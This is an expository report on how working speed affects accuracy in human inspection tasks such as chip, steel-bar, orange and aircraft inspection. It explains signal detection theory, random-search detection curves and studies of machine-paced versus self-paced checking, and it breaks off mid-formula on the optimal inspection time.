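# Speed and accuracy in human inspection and verification work

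## What inspection studies measure

Inspection means examining finished work to find defects before it reaches the people who will rely on it. Factory workers inspect castings and cloth, proofreaders inspect pages, pharmacists inspect prescriptions and auditors inspect accounts. In this report, "checker" means anyone who examines finished items and passes or rejects them. The inspection rate, or throughput, is the number of items, pages or lines a checker examines per unit of time.

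Researchers have studied visual inspection since the early twentieth century, and their most consistent finding is that inspectors make mistakes. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by Judi See, Colin Drury and colleagues (2017), puts the usual error rate at 20% to 30%. Rates as low as one in a thousand occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject tasks. However, "error rate" can mean several things, and the differences matter when speed is also considered.

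### The four outcomes of a check

A check can end in four ways, because an item is either defective or sound and the checker either rejects it or passes it. For example, if 20 of 1,000 items are defective, a checker who misses 30% of the defective items and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones will correctly reject 14 items, miss 6, wrongly reject 49 and correctly pass 931.

| | Checker rejects | Checker passes |
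|---|---|---|
| 20 defective items | 14 defects found | 6 defects missed |
| 980 sound items | 49 false alarms | 931 sound items passed |

The detection probability is the share of the defects present that the checker finds, here 14 out of 20, or 70%. The miss rate is the remaining 30%. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a defect before anyone checks them, here 2%. The escape rate is the share of all items that leave the check with an undetected defect:

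escape rate = prevalence × miss rate = 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

That is 0.6% of the items. The miss rate measures how well the check works, while the escape rate measures how many defective items reach the customer or patient. If one item in a thousand is defective, a checker who misses half of all defects has an escape rate of only 0.05%.

Now suppose the volume doubles to 2,000 items, the checker gets no extra time, and the miss rate rises to 45%. At the same prevalence there are 40 defects, and 18 of them get through. Doubling the volume alone would have raised the escapes from 6 to 12, and the higher miss rate adds the other 6. The escape rate rises from 0.6% to 0.9%. The 45% is an invented figure, and the actual effect of haste on the miss rate would have to be measured.

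Misses and false alarms also affect different people in different ways. See and colleagues point out that in manufacturing, a miss can become a "quality escape", while a false alarm adds production cost and waste. Misses are much more common than false alarms.

### Seeing better and rejecting more

Any checker can lower their miss rate by rejecting more items, without getting better at telling good items from bad. A checker who rejected everything would miss no defects but would also reject every good item. Signal detection theory, which grew out of mid-20th-century work on detecting faint signals in noisy channels such as radar, lets researchers measure a checker's ability to tell good items from bad separately from their willingness to reject.

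*Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) illustrates the idea with an inspector who judges coins by their look, their weight and the sound they make when dropped. No two coins give quite the same impression. Faulty coins seem worse on average, but some good ones seem bad and some faulty ones seem fine, so the two ranges of impressions overlap. The inspector therefore has to decide how much suspicion is enough to reject a coin. This cut-off is the criterion, and it reflects how willing the inspector is to reject. Discriminability is how far apart the two ranges lie. It is separate from the criterion and depends on the inspector's perception and on the coins.

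The standard measure of discriminability is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two ranges in units of their standard deviation. In the simplest version of the theory, both ranges follow a normal curve of the same width, and

d′ = z(detection probability) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives a pair of cases from a test of memory for faces. One person correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to know half of the new ones. Averaged over old and new faces, their scores are 84% and 74% correct, so the first person seems to have the better memory. Yet d′ is about 2 for both, and they differ only in how readily they say yes.

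The same thing happens with real parts. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015) reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. By the formula above, d′ is about 1.4. Inspectors with the same d′ and a stricter criterion for rejecting parts could have rejected 65% of the defective parts and 15% of the good ones. Their miss rate would have been 35% instead of 15%, although their ability to tell defective parts from good ones was the same. In a batch of 1,000 parts at 2% prevalence, inspectors using the looser criterion would catch four more defective parts and scrap 196 more good ones. That trade-off may be sensible for a nuclear weapon.

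A detection probability is an average over easy and hard defects, even when the false alarm rate is also known. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014), a set of slides issued while the experiment was still running, gives preliminary figures. Inspectors spent about a minute on each part, and their accuracy ranged from roughly 10% to 90% depending on the type of defect. A change in the mix of defects could move the overall miss rate as much as a change of pace could.

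What moves the criterion? Embrey lists the expected number of defects, the costs of each kind of mistake, and social pressure. An inspector who knows that a batch came from a faulty machine will reject borderline items more readily, and so will one who is checking parts for a spacecraft. An inspector who fears that too many rejections will cost a colleague a job may let borderline work through. Signal detection theory also has a formula for the criterion that gives the best expected result. The checker should reject an item when the evidence is more likely to come from a defective item than from a sound one by at least this factor:

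(share of sound items ÷ share of defective items) × (value of passing a sound item + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of finding a defect + cost of a miss)

At 2% prevalence, the first term is 98 ÷ 2, or 49. If finding a defect and sparing a sound item matter equally, the checker should reject an item only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a defective item as from a sound one. This is one reason to expect more misses when defects are rare. If finding a defect matters 49 times as much as sparing a sound item, that ratio drops to 1. Checkers work from their own guesses about prevalence and how a mistake would affect them, and either guess may differ from the employer's figures.

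The formula for d′ assumes that impressions of defective items vary exactly as much as impressions of sound ones, but often they do not. Embrey found that a version with unequal spreads fitted the inspection of photographs of nuclear particles. He reproduces a worked example with three pairs of results, in which the detection probabilities are 50%, 69% and 84% and the false alarm rates are 7%, 31% and 69%. If the spreads are equal, d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.0 to 0.5, as if the observer were getting worse. If defective items vary twice as much as sound ones, all three pairs reflect the same discriminability and only the criterion has changed. Researchers cannot tell which interpretation is right from a single pair, so they ask checkers how confident they are in each decision, which gives several pairs from one session.

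See and colleagues note that too little time for inspection leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms. If so, inspectors working at a slower pace may catch more defects partly because they are readier to reject items, and a study that reports only misses will make extra time look more useful than it is.

### The unknown denominator

Many organisations count the errors their checkers catch, but this count alone does not show the miss rate. In the example above, the unhurried checker found 14 defects in 1,000 items, and the hurried one found 22 in 2,000. The count rose by more than half, while the number of missed defects tripled. Calculating the probability of detection requires dividing the number of defects caught by the number present, which nobody knows in ordinary work.

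Hospital studies show how badly a count of reported errors can mislead. *What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney and found 12,567 prescribing errors. Staff had filed incident reports on about 1.2 in every 1,000 of them. Of the 539 errors that were likely to harm a patient, staff had failed to detect 421, or 78%. The researchers also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses of medicine. More than a quarter of the doses involved at least one error, and none of those errors was reported. The hospital with more incident reports had fewer prescribing errors at audit, so ranking the two by their reports would have put them in the wrong order. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) found similarly low reporting at two children's hospitals, where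 staff had reported 36 of 11,302 prescribing errors and none of 2,883 errors in giving medicines.

Software teams have the same difficulty, because a review that finds few defects may mean that the document is good or that the review was poor. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) adds that requiring a certain number of finds per page tempts inspectors to stop once they reach it. Researchers have three ways to determine or estimate the total number of defects, and each has a characteristic bias.

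Seeded errors are known defects planted among the items to be checked. If a checker finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the detection probability is 80%. If the checker also finds 40 real errors, an estimated 50 were present. This calculation holds only if planted and real errors are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted software defects are much easier to find, which would make the true miss rate higher than estimated.

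Independent re-checking has a further person examine the same items without knowing the earlier result. The Sydney audit was a check of this kind. The auditors presumably missed some errors too, which makes their total a minimum. With two fallible checkers one can go further and borrow a method that biologists use to count wild animals:

estimated total = (defects found by A × defects found by B) ÷ defects found by both

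If A finds 20, B finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The two lists contain 25 different defects, so about five remain to be found. The method again relies on the assumption that all defects are equally easy to find. When some are obvious, both checkers find those, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. Briand and colleagues had software professionals at NASA inspect requirements documents for which they had a defect count, and used the results to test the method and its refinements. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough.

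Later discovery means waiting for defects to surface in use. The defect counts for some of the NASA documents in that study came from faults that developers ran into in later phases of the work. This method needs no artificial errors, but it is slow, and it misses any defect that never caused trouble or that nobody traced to its source.

### Experiments and field comparisons

To find out how speed affects the miss rate, researchers need to measure it at more than one speed. They can set the pace themselves and measure how errors change, or they can compare people in a workplace who already work fast with those who already work slowly. Studies of checking use both methods, and the two deserve different degrees of trust.

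*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), a review of laboratory work on quick decisions, makes the case for setting the pace. People who choose their own pace balance speed and accuracy differently, so a difference in their error rates may reflect ability, the difficulty of the task or a preference. Asking them to be both fast and accurate does not help, because the two demands conflict. Experimenters therefore impose a deadline or reward speed. In one scheme that Heitz describes, a fast correct answer always earned one point. When the experimenter wanted speed, a slow correct answer lost half a point and a fast wrong one lost a tenth of a point. When the experimenter wanted accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. Testing people at several speeds in this way gives a whole curve of accuracy against time, rather than the single point on it that a test at one pace gives.

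Sorting existing results by the time they took is a poor substitute for varying the time allowed. In Heitz's simulated data for three deadlines, accuracy rose from 50% at the shortest to 90% at the longest. Within any one deadline, however, slower answers could be more accurate than quicker ones, less accurate or no different, depending only on whether wrong answers took less or more time than right ones. These decisions take a fraction of a second, but the same problem affects longer tasks. A reviewer who spends a long time on a difficult page and still misses the error adds a slow failure to the records, which makes extra time look harmful.

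Comparisons between workers have a similar weakness. A skilled checker may be both quick and accurate, which hides the effect of speed on accuracy, and a careless one may be quick and inaccurate, which exaggerates it. Ann Speed, a contributor to See and colleagues' paper, reports that across seven studies with more than 1,000 airport security officers, differences between individuals were often far larger than the effects of anything the experimenters varied. No test or group of tests that her team tried explained more than 4% of the variance in accuracy, so researchers are unlikely to be able to correct for ability afterwards.

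Workplaces also differ in ways that help speed and accuracy at once. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* (1994) deals with the apparent contradiction that speed and accuracy should trade off within a given task, yet measures that improve the quality of a whole system can also raise its output. Hurrying a checker moves that person along an existing trade-off curve, whereas better lighting, say, could shift the curve. A factory that is both faster and more accurate than its neighbour is therefore not evidence that hurrying checkers is harmless.

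Experiments have a drawback too, because people may not behave in a test as they do at work. Speed's team tried to reduce this difference by building software that imitates the real X-ray console and running it amid the noise of airport checkpoints. Field data come from real work, and they are more persuasive when something outside the checker's control, such as a new quota, changes the time available.

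For both kinds of evidence, the questions are how much the probability of detecting a defect falls as the time per item shrinks, and whether it falls regularly enough to estimate a half-detection throughput. This is the inspection rate above which a checker finds fewer than half of the defects present.

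## Factory inspection and the time needed to find a defect

Factory inspectors miss more defects when they work faster, and the pattern is much the same whatever the product. Colin Drury, a specialist in the human side of inspection, drew this conclusion from seven studies in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973). He considered speed one of the main influences on accuracy and used the relationship to calculate the most economical pace. His theoretical models only partly explained the results. Measurements on microchips, steel bars, castings and oranges show both the common pattern and where the models don't fit.

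### Microchips at five speeds

In *Studies of Visual Inspection* (1973), Schoonard, Gould and Miller tested nine experienced chip inspectors at IBM. The inspectors' job was to look through a microscope and remove chips that worked electrically but had visible flaws, such as surface damage or a faulty coating. Of the 990 chips in the test, 18% had a flaw. At their normal pace of a few seconds per chip, the inspectors passed 23% of the flawed chips and rejected 2% of the sound ones.

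The researchers then had the same people work at four other speeds, from twice their normal pace to a third of it. A dial with two pointers showed each inspector whether she was ahead of or behind the set pace. The last column of the table covers the hardest flaws to see, which were circuit features that touched each other or were too narrow at one point.

| Time per chip, relative to normal | Flawed chips passed | Chips with touching or narrowed features passed |
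|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.6% | 86.4% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 56.0% |
| 1.5 | 16.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 46.5% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 42.6% |

Inspectors had six times as long per chip at the slowest pace as at the fastest, but the miss rate fell by less than half. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first 50% of extra time, and the differences among the three slow speeds were not statistically significant. Inspectors also found the slow speeds tedious. False alarms stayed between about 2% and 3% throughout, so inspectors were not catching more flawed chips just by rejecting more chips of every kind. Their ability to tell flawed chips from sound ones, calculated as d′, rose from about 2.6 at the fastest pace to 2.9 at the slowest.

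Inspectors missed some kinds of flaw far more often than others, which the overall figures don't show. They missed about 6% of chips with too little clearance at the edge, whether they worked at normal speed or twice as fast. They missed more than half of those with touching or narrowed features at normal speed, and 86% at twice that speed. The pace at which inspectors detect half the flaws therefore depends on the kind of flaw, and for the hardest kind it was slower than their normal pace.

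Inspectors who work faster than their colleagues are not always less accurate. In a separate experiment with slides of chips, Schoonard and colleagues compared eye movements and accuracy for five inspectors. The two most accurate averaged 2.6 seconds and about nine glances per slide, while the two least accurate averaged 4.0 seconds and about fifteen glances. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) reported that a study by Thackray of simulated aircraft inspection found no relationship between speed and accuracy. Both results are consistent with the experiment on pace, because differences in skill between inspectors can hide the effect of hurrying on accuracy.

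### Random search

The usual explanation for these diminishing returns starts with how inspectors' eyes move. They jump from point to point and take in useful information only during the pauses, about three a second. In *Good Practices in Visual Inspection*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Drury and Watson (2002) use the term "visual lobe" for the area in which an inspector can detect a defect during one pause. This area is larger when the defect stands out from its background and smaller when the background is cluttered.

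Suppose an item is 30 times as large as the visual lobe and contains one defect. The inspector glances at a random point for a third of a second, then at another random point, without remembering where they have already looked. They notice the defect whenever it falls within the lobe. The chance of success on each glance is then 1 in 30. Call this chance s and the length of a glance g. The rest follows in four steps:

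1. One glance fails with probability 1 − s.
2. All of the first n glances fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, because each glance is independent of the others.
3. In t seconds the inspector makes t/g glances, so the miss rate after t seconds is (1 − s) raised to the power t/g.
4. When s is small, 1 − s is almost equal to exp(−s), so the miss rate is close to exp(−st/g).

The inspector needs 1/s glances on average to find the defect, which takes g/s seconds. This average is the search time constant, τ (the Greek letter tau). Here it is one third of a second times 30, or 10 seconds. Putting τ into the last step gives the detection curve for random search:

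p(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

With τ = 10 seconds, the inspector finds the defect 39% of the time in 5 seconds, 63% in 10 seconds and 86% in 20 seconds. Detection reaches 50% at 0.69τ, or about 7 seconds. At that detection rate, an inspector who did nothing but search could check about 520 items an hour. Doubling the time squares the miss rate, which makes the curve easy to test. A miss rate of 61% at 5 seconds becomes 37% at 10 and 14% at 20.

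The value of τ depends on the task and the person:

τ = (length of a glance × area of the item) ÷ (area of the lobe × chance of noticing a defect inside it)

Halving the search area halves τ, and so does doubling the size of the lobe. If the item has several identical defects, the average time to find the first one is τ divided by the number of defects. Drury and Watson see little to gain from shorter glances, which are hard to train.

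The mathematics comes from search theory. According to *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), the field began in the US Navy during the Second World War, when the Anti-Submarine Warfare Operations Research Group needed efficient ways to find hostile submarines. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, derived an equation of the same form for a searcher who covers an area of sea at random. In factory inspection, the inspector corresponds to the aircraft, the crack to the submarine, and the visual lobe to the strip of water that the crew can watch.

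The harm from a sixfold speed-up depends on how much time the inspector had to begin with. Going from 18τ per item to 3τ, or from three minutes to 30 seconds in this example, lowers detection only from practically 100% to 95%. Going from 6τ to τ lowers it from 99.8% to 63%, and going from 3τ to τ/2 lowers it from 95% to 39%. A manager who knows that one factory sped up sixfold without much trouble therefore cannot infer that another could do the same, unless they also know τ for both tasks.

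### Systematic search

An inspector who never looked at the same place twice would do better than one who searched at random. Thirty glances would cover the whole item, and the chance of having found the defect would rise at a constant rate, reaching 50% after 5 seconds and 100% after 10. With random search, the chance is 39% after 5 seconds and 63% after 10.

*Predicting Search Performance for Multiple Targets* (Morawski, Drury and Karwan, 1980) treats these two curves as the extremes between which real search might fall. Eye-movement studies support a mixture of the two. Drury and Watson report that circuit board inspectors appear to search at random, while aircraft structure inspectors show some order in their search. Even so, Drury and Watson find that the random model predicts well how often inspectors detect a defect in a given time.

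One reason may be that an inspector can look straight at a defect and not see it. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets*, a NASA paper on searching computer displays, deals with this case. If an inspector notices a defect only half the time it falls within the lobe, one complete systematic pass finds 50% of defects, a second brings the total to 75% and a third to 88%. The straight line becomes a series of shorter, flatter lines, which together look much more like the random curve. Systematic search still finds more defects in the same time. In the example above, two passes take 20 seconds and find 75%, while random search with the same chance of noticing a defect would find 63%.

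### Deciding whether a mark is a defect

After finding a mark, an inspector still has to decide whether it is serious enough to reject the item. Embrey makes this division in his account of inspection, in which the inspector first acquires the evidence, then decides whether there is a defect, identifies its type and takes action. Errors in the decision put a limit on what further searching can achieve. If c is the share of located defects that the inspector correctly rejects, then

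detection probability = c × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

The detection rate cannot rise above the ceiling c, however long the inspector looks. With τ = 10 seconds and a ceiling of 80%, the inspector catches 51% of defects in 10 seconds, 69% in 20 seconds and just under 80% in a minute. Catching half of them takes 9.8 seconds, compared with 6.9 seconds without decision errors. If the ceiling is below 50%, the inspector cannot catch half the defects at any pace.

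Extra time improves visual search but not the decision about whether a flaw is bad enough to report. Drury and Watson give the example of judging a visible patch of corrosion. After a second or two, the inspector has all the information that looking can provide. A ruler or a torch held at a different angle can improve the decision because it supplies new information. Human-factors researchers call such a task data-limited, and they use the term resource-limited for tasks such as visual search, where more time or effort helps.

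Schoonard and colleagues found an example in the drops of solder on their chips. A chip was defective if a drop had lost more than a certain proportion of its volume. In an informal test with photographs of borderline cases, nine people accepted 86% of the defective chips. They were comparing diameters instead of volumes, and a drop that is 10% narrower has lost 27% of its volume. Looking at the photographs for longer would not have corrected this misunderstanding.

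The two-stage model also explains why false alarms can rise with inspection time even if the inspector's standards stay the same. A longer search finds more defects, but also more harmless scratches and dirt marks. If the inspector mistakes a fixed proportion of these marks for defects, more good items are rejected. A rise in false alarms at slow speeds therefore does not prove that inspectors have become more willing to reject items.

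Spencer, Schurman and Drury separated search failures from decision failures in an aircraft inspection experiment that Drury and Watson describe. The researchers filmed inspectors looking for cracks around rivets. When an inspector stopped to move a torch, change viewing angle or feel the metal, they counted this as a decision about a possible crack. If the inspector passed a crack without stopping, they counted it as a failed search. The eleven inspectors located about 60% of the cracks on average, and failed searches accounted for most of the misses. Someone who applied signal detection theory to the final results alone might have wrongly blamed these misses on an overly strict criterion.

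### How well the curves fit

The random-search curve fits some industrial data well once it allows for time spent on other tasks. Drury and Watson reproduce results from the steel industry, where inspectors used magnetic particles to reveal flaws in bars. The fitted curve has τ = 1.45 minutes, but it starts at 1.33 minutes instead of zero because handling the bar, marking defects and making decisions also take time. Because this time is fixed, an inspector who halves the total time per bar from four minutes to two cuts the searching time by three quarters, from 2.67 minutes to 0.67. On the fitted curve, detection falls from 84% to 37%.

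Pasternak, Lidror and Engel (1989) describe a larger test in an Israeli packing house in *The effect of the incidence of defect on orange inspection time*. They ran 188 tests of 1,000 oranges each with a team of four experienced sorters, who did not know a test was under way. An expert had sorted the fruit beforehand, and the researchers had marked it with a dye that glowed only under ultraviolet light, so they could count what the sorters missed. They kept the conveyor at a constant speed and varied how much fruit they put on it. The table shows the share of defective oranges the sorters removed, with the values from the fitted curve in brackets.

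| Minutes per 1,000 oranges | Serious defects removed | Slight defects removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 46% (43%) | 14% (13%) |
| 6.9 | 59% (56%) | 21% (20%) |
| 9.7 | 60% (64%) | 25% (26%) |
| 13.9 | 72% (74%) | 38% (34%) |

The curves fit the results closely, but the researchers estimated them from the same tests, so the fit does not show how well the curves would predict new results. In the fitted equations, τ is about 13 minutes per 1,000 oranges for serious defects and 37 minutes for slight ones. The sorters caught fewer than half of the slight defects at every pace tested. They caught at least half of the serious defects at every pace except the fastest.

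The curve for serious defects, if extended back to zero time, gives a detection probability of 24%, which is impossible for someone who has not yet looked. Some serious defects were probably so obvious that sorters found them almost at once, and a single τ cannot describe both those and the less obvious ones. The equation is useful within the range of speeds that Pasternak and colleagues tested, but is unsafe to use for much faster work.

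The same team found that detection did not depend on whether 10% or 50% of the incoming fruit was defective. This leaves open what happens when defects are rare. *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), based on a long factory trial, found that detection dropped as incoming quality improved, and describes this drop as usual.

Pure random search fits the chip experiment much less well. At the fastest pace, the inspectors missed 29.6% of flawed chips. Since doubling the time should square the miss rate, they should have missed about 9% at normal speed, but they missed 23%. With six times as long per chip as at the fastest pace, they should have missed fewer than one in a thousand, but they missed 16%. A ceiling of about 83% on detection would explain why the miss rate stopped falling, but the misses that remain despite extra time need not all be decision errors.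 Schoonard and colleagues thought that the touching and narrowed features were hard to see but easy to judge. When inspectors used a viewing screen with lower resolution than the microscope, their miss rate for these flaws rose from 56% to 77%. The inspectors were also new to the screen, but the result suggests that some flaws were close to the limit of what the equipment could show, and looking again would not help with a flaw that the inspector cannot see.

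The inspectors' consistency is further evidence against treating each miss as chance. When the same inspector saw the same chips twice at the same speed, she gave the same verdict on 97% of them. If errors had been independent between viewings, with every flawed chip equally likely to be passed and every sound one equally likely to be rejected, verdicts would have differed on about 10% of the chips instead of 3%. Most of the errors must have come from particular chips that the inspector repeatedly misjudged or failed to see properly. The eye-movement records also conflict with purely random search, since inspectors seldom looked at the same area of a chip again.

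A mixture of easy and hard defects can make detection appear to have a ceiling when it has none. Suppose inspectors find half of the defects with τ = 2 seconds and the other half with τ = 30 seconds. Overall detection is 54% at 5 seconds, 64% at 10 and 74% at 20. A researcher who stopped at 20 seconds might infer a ceiling well below 100%, but detection would reach 93% after a minute. To distinguish a ceiling from a slow rise, researchers need to test very slow inspection speeds and report each kind of defect separately.

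Researchers can measure the speed-accuracy curve by letting people search for a fixed time and counting how many find the target, or by letting them search until they find it and recording how long they take. Drury and Forsman (1996), in *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search*, compared the two methods with twelve practised people searching a computer-generated display. Only one of fifteen comparisons showed a significant difference, about what one would expect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The result supports letting people finish the search, which requires fewer test items and less of their time. However, the experiment tested only visual search, without the decisions and hard-to-see flaws that put a ceiling on accuracy in factories.

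### Improving speed and accuracy together

In *The speed-accuracy trade-off in industry*, Drury separated changes of pace from changes that shift the whole curve. He and Watson later used the steel bars to show how much such a shift can improve detection. One option is to cut handling and paperwork time from 1.33 minutes to 0.33. Another is to make the search more efficient, for example through better lighting or training, which lowers τ from 1.45 minutes to 1.00. The table gives the detection probabilities calculated from their curves.

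| Time per bar | Original method | Less handling time | More efficient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 37% | 68% | 49% |
| 4 minutes | 84% | 92% | 93% |
| 8 minutes | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Less handling helps most when inspectors are in a hurry, because it restores a large share of their search time. More efficient search helps most at moderate speeds. With the shorter τ, an inspector who spends 3.5 minutes per bar would find 89% of the flaws, compared with 84% in four minutes with the original method, so the factory would inspect more bars and miss fewer flaws.

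Some changes made in practice have worked in this way. Schmidt, Schmidt and Jarabek, whose results Drury and Watson reproduce, tested inspectors of alloy castings at four speeds. They added a third fluorescent tube and a yellow spotlight over the inspector's shoulder to make defects stand out. With the new lighting, inspectors caught more of the defects and accepted more of the sound castings. In the factory trial mentioned above, giving inspectors quicker feedback halved the percentage of faults they missed. Training can also have a large effect. Kleiner and Drury trained two novices to inspect jet-engine bearings, and after two days the novices outperformed inspectors with 15 years' experience.

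Better conditions do not always help. Drury and Spencer had 24 mechanics and inspectors look for small cracks around rivets with two kinds of torch, under general lighting that was either dim or ten times as strong. Neither the lighting nor the type of torch made a significant difference. Since everyone had a torch, the general lighting may have mattered less than it did for the castings. A change helps only if it removes whatever is limiting the inspector, and identifying that limit requires a test on the actual job.

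Keeping a steady pace can also raise accuracy without adding time. On the original steel-bar curve, an inspector who spends four minutes on every bar finds 84% of the flaws. One who spends two minutes on half of the bars and six on the rest takes the same total time but finds only 67%, because the additional flaws missed on the two-minute bars outnumber the additional flaws found on the six-minute bars.

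## When a machine or a quota sets the pace

The steel-bar inspector who spent two minutes on some bars and six on others lost accuracy because the same detection curve applied to every bar. In most work, some items are harder to check than others, and a checker who can tell them apart does better by varying the time spent on each. How the employer limits the time determines whether the checker can do this.

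A conveyor that brings a new item every ten seconds limits the time for each item. A supervisor who wants 360 items checked in an hour sets the same average, but the checker can spend four seconds on one item and sixteen on the next. Garrett, Melloy and Gramopadhye (2001), in *The effects of per-lot and per-item pacing on inspection performance*, call the first kind of limit per-item pacing and the second per-lot pacing. A checker with no limit chooses both the total time and how to divide it. If such a checker does better than one on a conveyor, it may be because they divided the time better or simply took more of it.

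### Two items and twenty seconds

Suppose a checker has 20 seconds to inspect two items, each with one defect. On the random-search curve, the mean time to find the defect (τ) is 2 seconds for the easy item and 20 seconds for the hard one. The table gives the detection probabilities for three ways of using the time.

| Use of the 20 seconds | Easy item | Hard item | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds on each | 99% | 39% | 69% |
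| 6 seconds on the easy item, 14 on the hard one | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| Up to 6 seconds on the easy item, moving on once the defect turns up | 95% | 59% | 77% |

With an equal split, the tenth second on the easy item adds only 0.4 percentage points to the chance of finding its defect, but the same second would add 3 points on the hard item. Moving time to the hard item increases the expected number of defects found until the split is about 6 seconds on the easy item and 14 on the hard one, where one more second would add the same amount on either.

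In the last row, the checker can also leave an item early. The checker spends 1.9 seconds on the easy item on average, which leaves about 18 seconds for the hard one. On a conveyor, the checker couldn't use the spare seconds on the hard item. This gain depends on finding defects. The checker has no reason to stop early on a sound item, so if 98% of items are sound, nearly every search runs to its full length. Dividing the time better would still gain about three points in this example.

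Even that gain requires the checker to know which item is hard. A checker who guesses wrong and gives 14 seconds to the easy item and 6 to the hard one finds 63% of the defects, fewer than with an equal split.

With only four seconds for both items, the checker finds the most defects by spending all four on the easy one. This finds 43% of defects on average, compared with 36% when the checker spends two seconds on each item. A strict batch quota therefore rewards checkers for skipping difficult items, which is bad if the difficult defects are the dangerous ones. With a conveyor, checkers give each item at least some attention.

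### Experiments on pacing

McFarling and Heimstra (1975) gave people 255 slides of printed circuits to inspect. For half of the participants, a machine changed the slide about every 12 seconds over a 52-minute session. The others changed the slides themselves, and the researchers asked them to try to finish in the same time. Schlegel and Beneke (1986) report in *A Study of Self-Paced and Machine-Paced Inspection* that the self-paced group found more defects and rated the task as less uncomfortable. Because this group had a loose limit for the whole set, the result is more about letting inspectors divide their time among slides than about letting them work without a limit. The two groups may also have differed in the total time they took.

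Eskew and Riche (1982) dealt with that problem by testing people in pairs. Both members of a pair inspected the same items at the same moment, but only one controlled when the next item appeared. Both members therefore spent the same time on each item. The person in control still did better, so extra time cannot be the whole explanation.

Schlegel and Beneke take this as evidence that control over the pace itself improves performance. The improvement may instead come from timings that suited one person better than the other. The design gave both people the same amount of time, but the person in control could spend longer on items they found difficult, while the partner had to follow timings that suited someone else.

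In Schlegel and Beneke's experiment, people adjusted their time to the difficulty of the task. Each display contained a cross made of the letter I, surrounded by a hundred scattered zeros. In a defective display, the cross was off centre, had one arm too long or contained a T in place of an I. Six students saw each display for half a second or one second before answering. Another six answered whenever they were ready. About half of the displays were defective, and the researchers measured the share of all answers that were correct.

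| Pacing | Looking for one kind of flaw | Looking for three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Half a second per display | 88% correct | 83% correct |
| One second per display | 95% correct | 86% correct |
| Self-paced | 96% correct in 0.84 seconds | 92% correct in 1.36 seconds |

On average, the self-paced students took 1.1 seconds and got 94% right, compared with 90% for the students who had one second. When there was one kind of flaw to look for, the self-paced students took less than a second and did about as well as the others. With three kinds, they took longer and were more accurate than the others. The self-paced times also include deciding and pressing a key, whereas the fixed times cover only viewing, so the self-paced students' advantage in viewing time was smaller than it looks.

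Each group had six people, so the four-point gap between self-pacing and a one-second limit could easily be chance. Schlegel and Beneke treat the two as equally accurate. They recommend self-pacing where production allows it. Where it does not, they would run a trial for each inspection job to find how much time the desired accuracy requires.

Another student experiment is harder to interpret. In *The Effect of Machine Pacing of Simulated Inspection Tasks* (Roll, 1981), 16 undergraduates looked for errors in slides of integrated circuits from a manufacturer's training programme. They worked for 18 minutes at each of two fixed paces and for two further sessions at their own speed. Roll reports that 19% of responses were correct at 15 seconds per slide, 16% at 30 seconds and 22% in both self-paced sessions. The 16% looks wrong, because the students averaged about eight correct responses at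 that pace and only 36 slides fit into 18 minutes, so the share should be nearer 23% if each slide called for one response. The last session was also always self-paced, and by then the students had had the most practice. Their heart rates rose from 69 beats a minute at rest to between 78 and 81 in every session, with no significant difference between the paces.

In *The effects of pacing on complex decision-making inspection performance* (1986), Coury and Drury found no effect of pacing on accuracy, despite large differences in the time allowed. They trained twelve people to sort a simulated product into four grades of quality, then tested them under six conditions that differed in speed and in how rigidly the pace was fixed. Of their measures, only heart rate variability, which they used as an index of mental effort, changed with the pacing.

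This result may differ from the others because sorting a product into grades depends heavily on judgement, and more time helps with searching far more than with judging. The heart-rate result suggests another explanation: people protected their accuracy by changing how hard they worked. If so, a short test would understate the drawbacks of a fast pace, because people may be unable to keep up the effort for a whole shift. Roll describes a study by Johansson, Aronsson and Lindström (1978) in which workers with repetitive, machine-regulated jobs excreted more adrenaline than colleagues with more flexible work. Those jobs also demanded constant attention and restricted movement, so the machine's pace may not have been the cause.

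Self-pacing helped in McFarling and Heimstra's experiment and in Eskew and Riche's, and the other three experiments give no good reason to think it does harm. All five used simulated work, and none tested people over weeks with a supervisor counting their output.

### Choosing to stop too soon

Checkers who set their own pace may work too fast. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* is one of two papers that calculate the best speed by weighing the cost of time against the cost of errors. A simple version of this calculation, which assumes random search, shows why a checker and an employer may want different speeds.

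Each further second of searching is worth the chance that it reveals a defect, multiplied by the cost of missing one. That chance shrinks as the search goes on, because a defect that was there would probably have turned up already. The checker should stop when another second costs more than it is worth. If q is the prevalence, V the cost of a missed defect and k the cost of a second's work, and if defects are rare, the best time per item is

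t = τ × ln(qV ÷ kτ)

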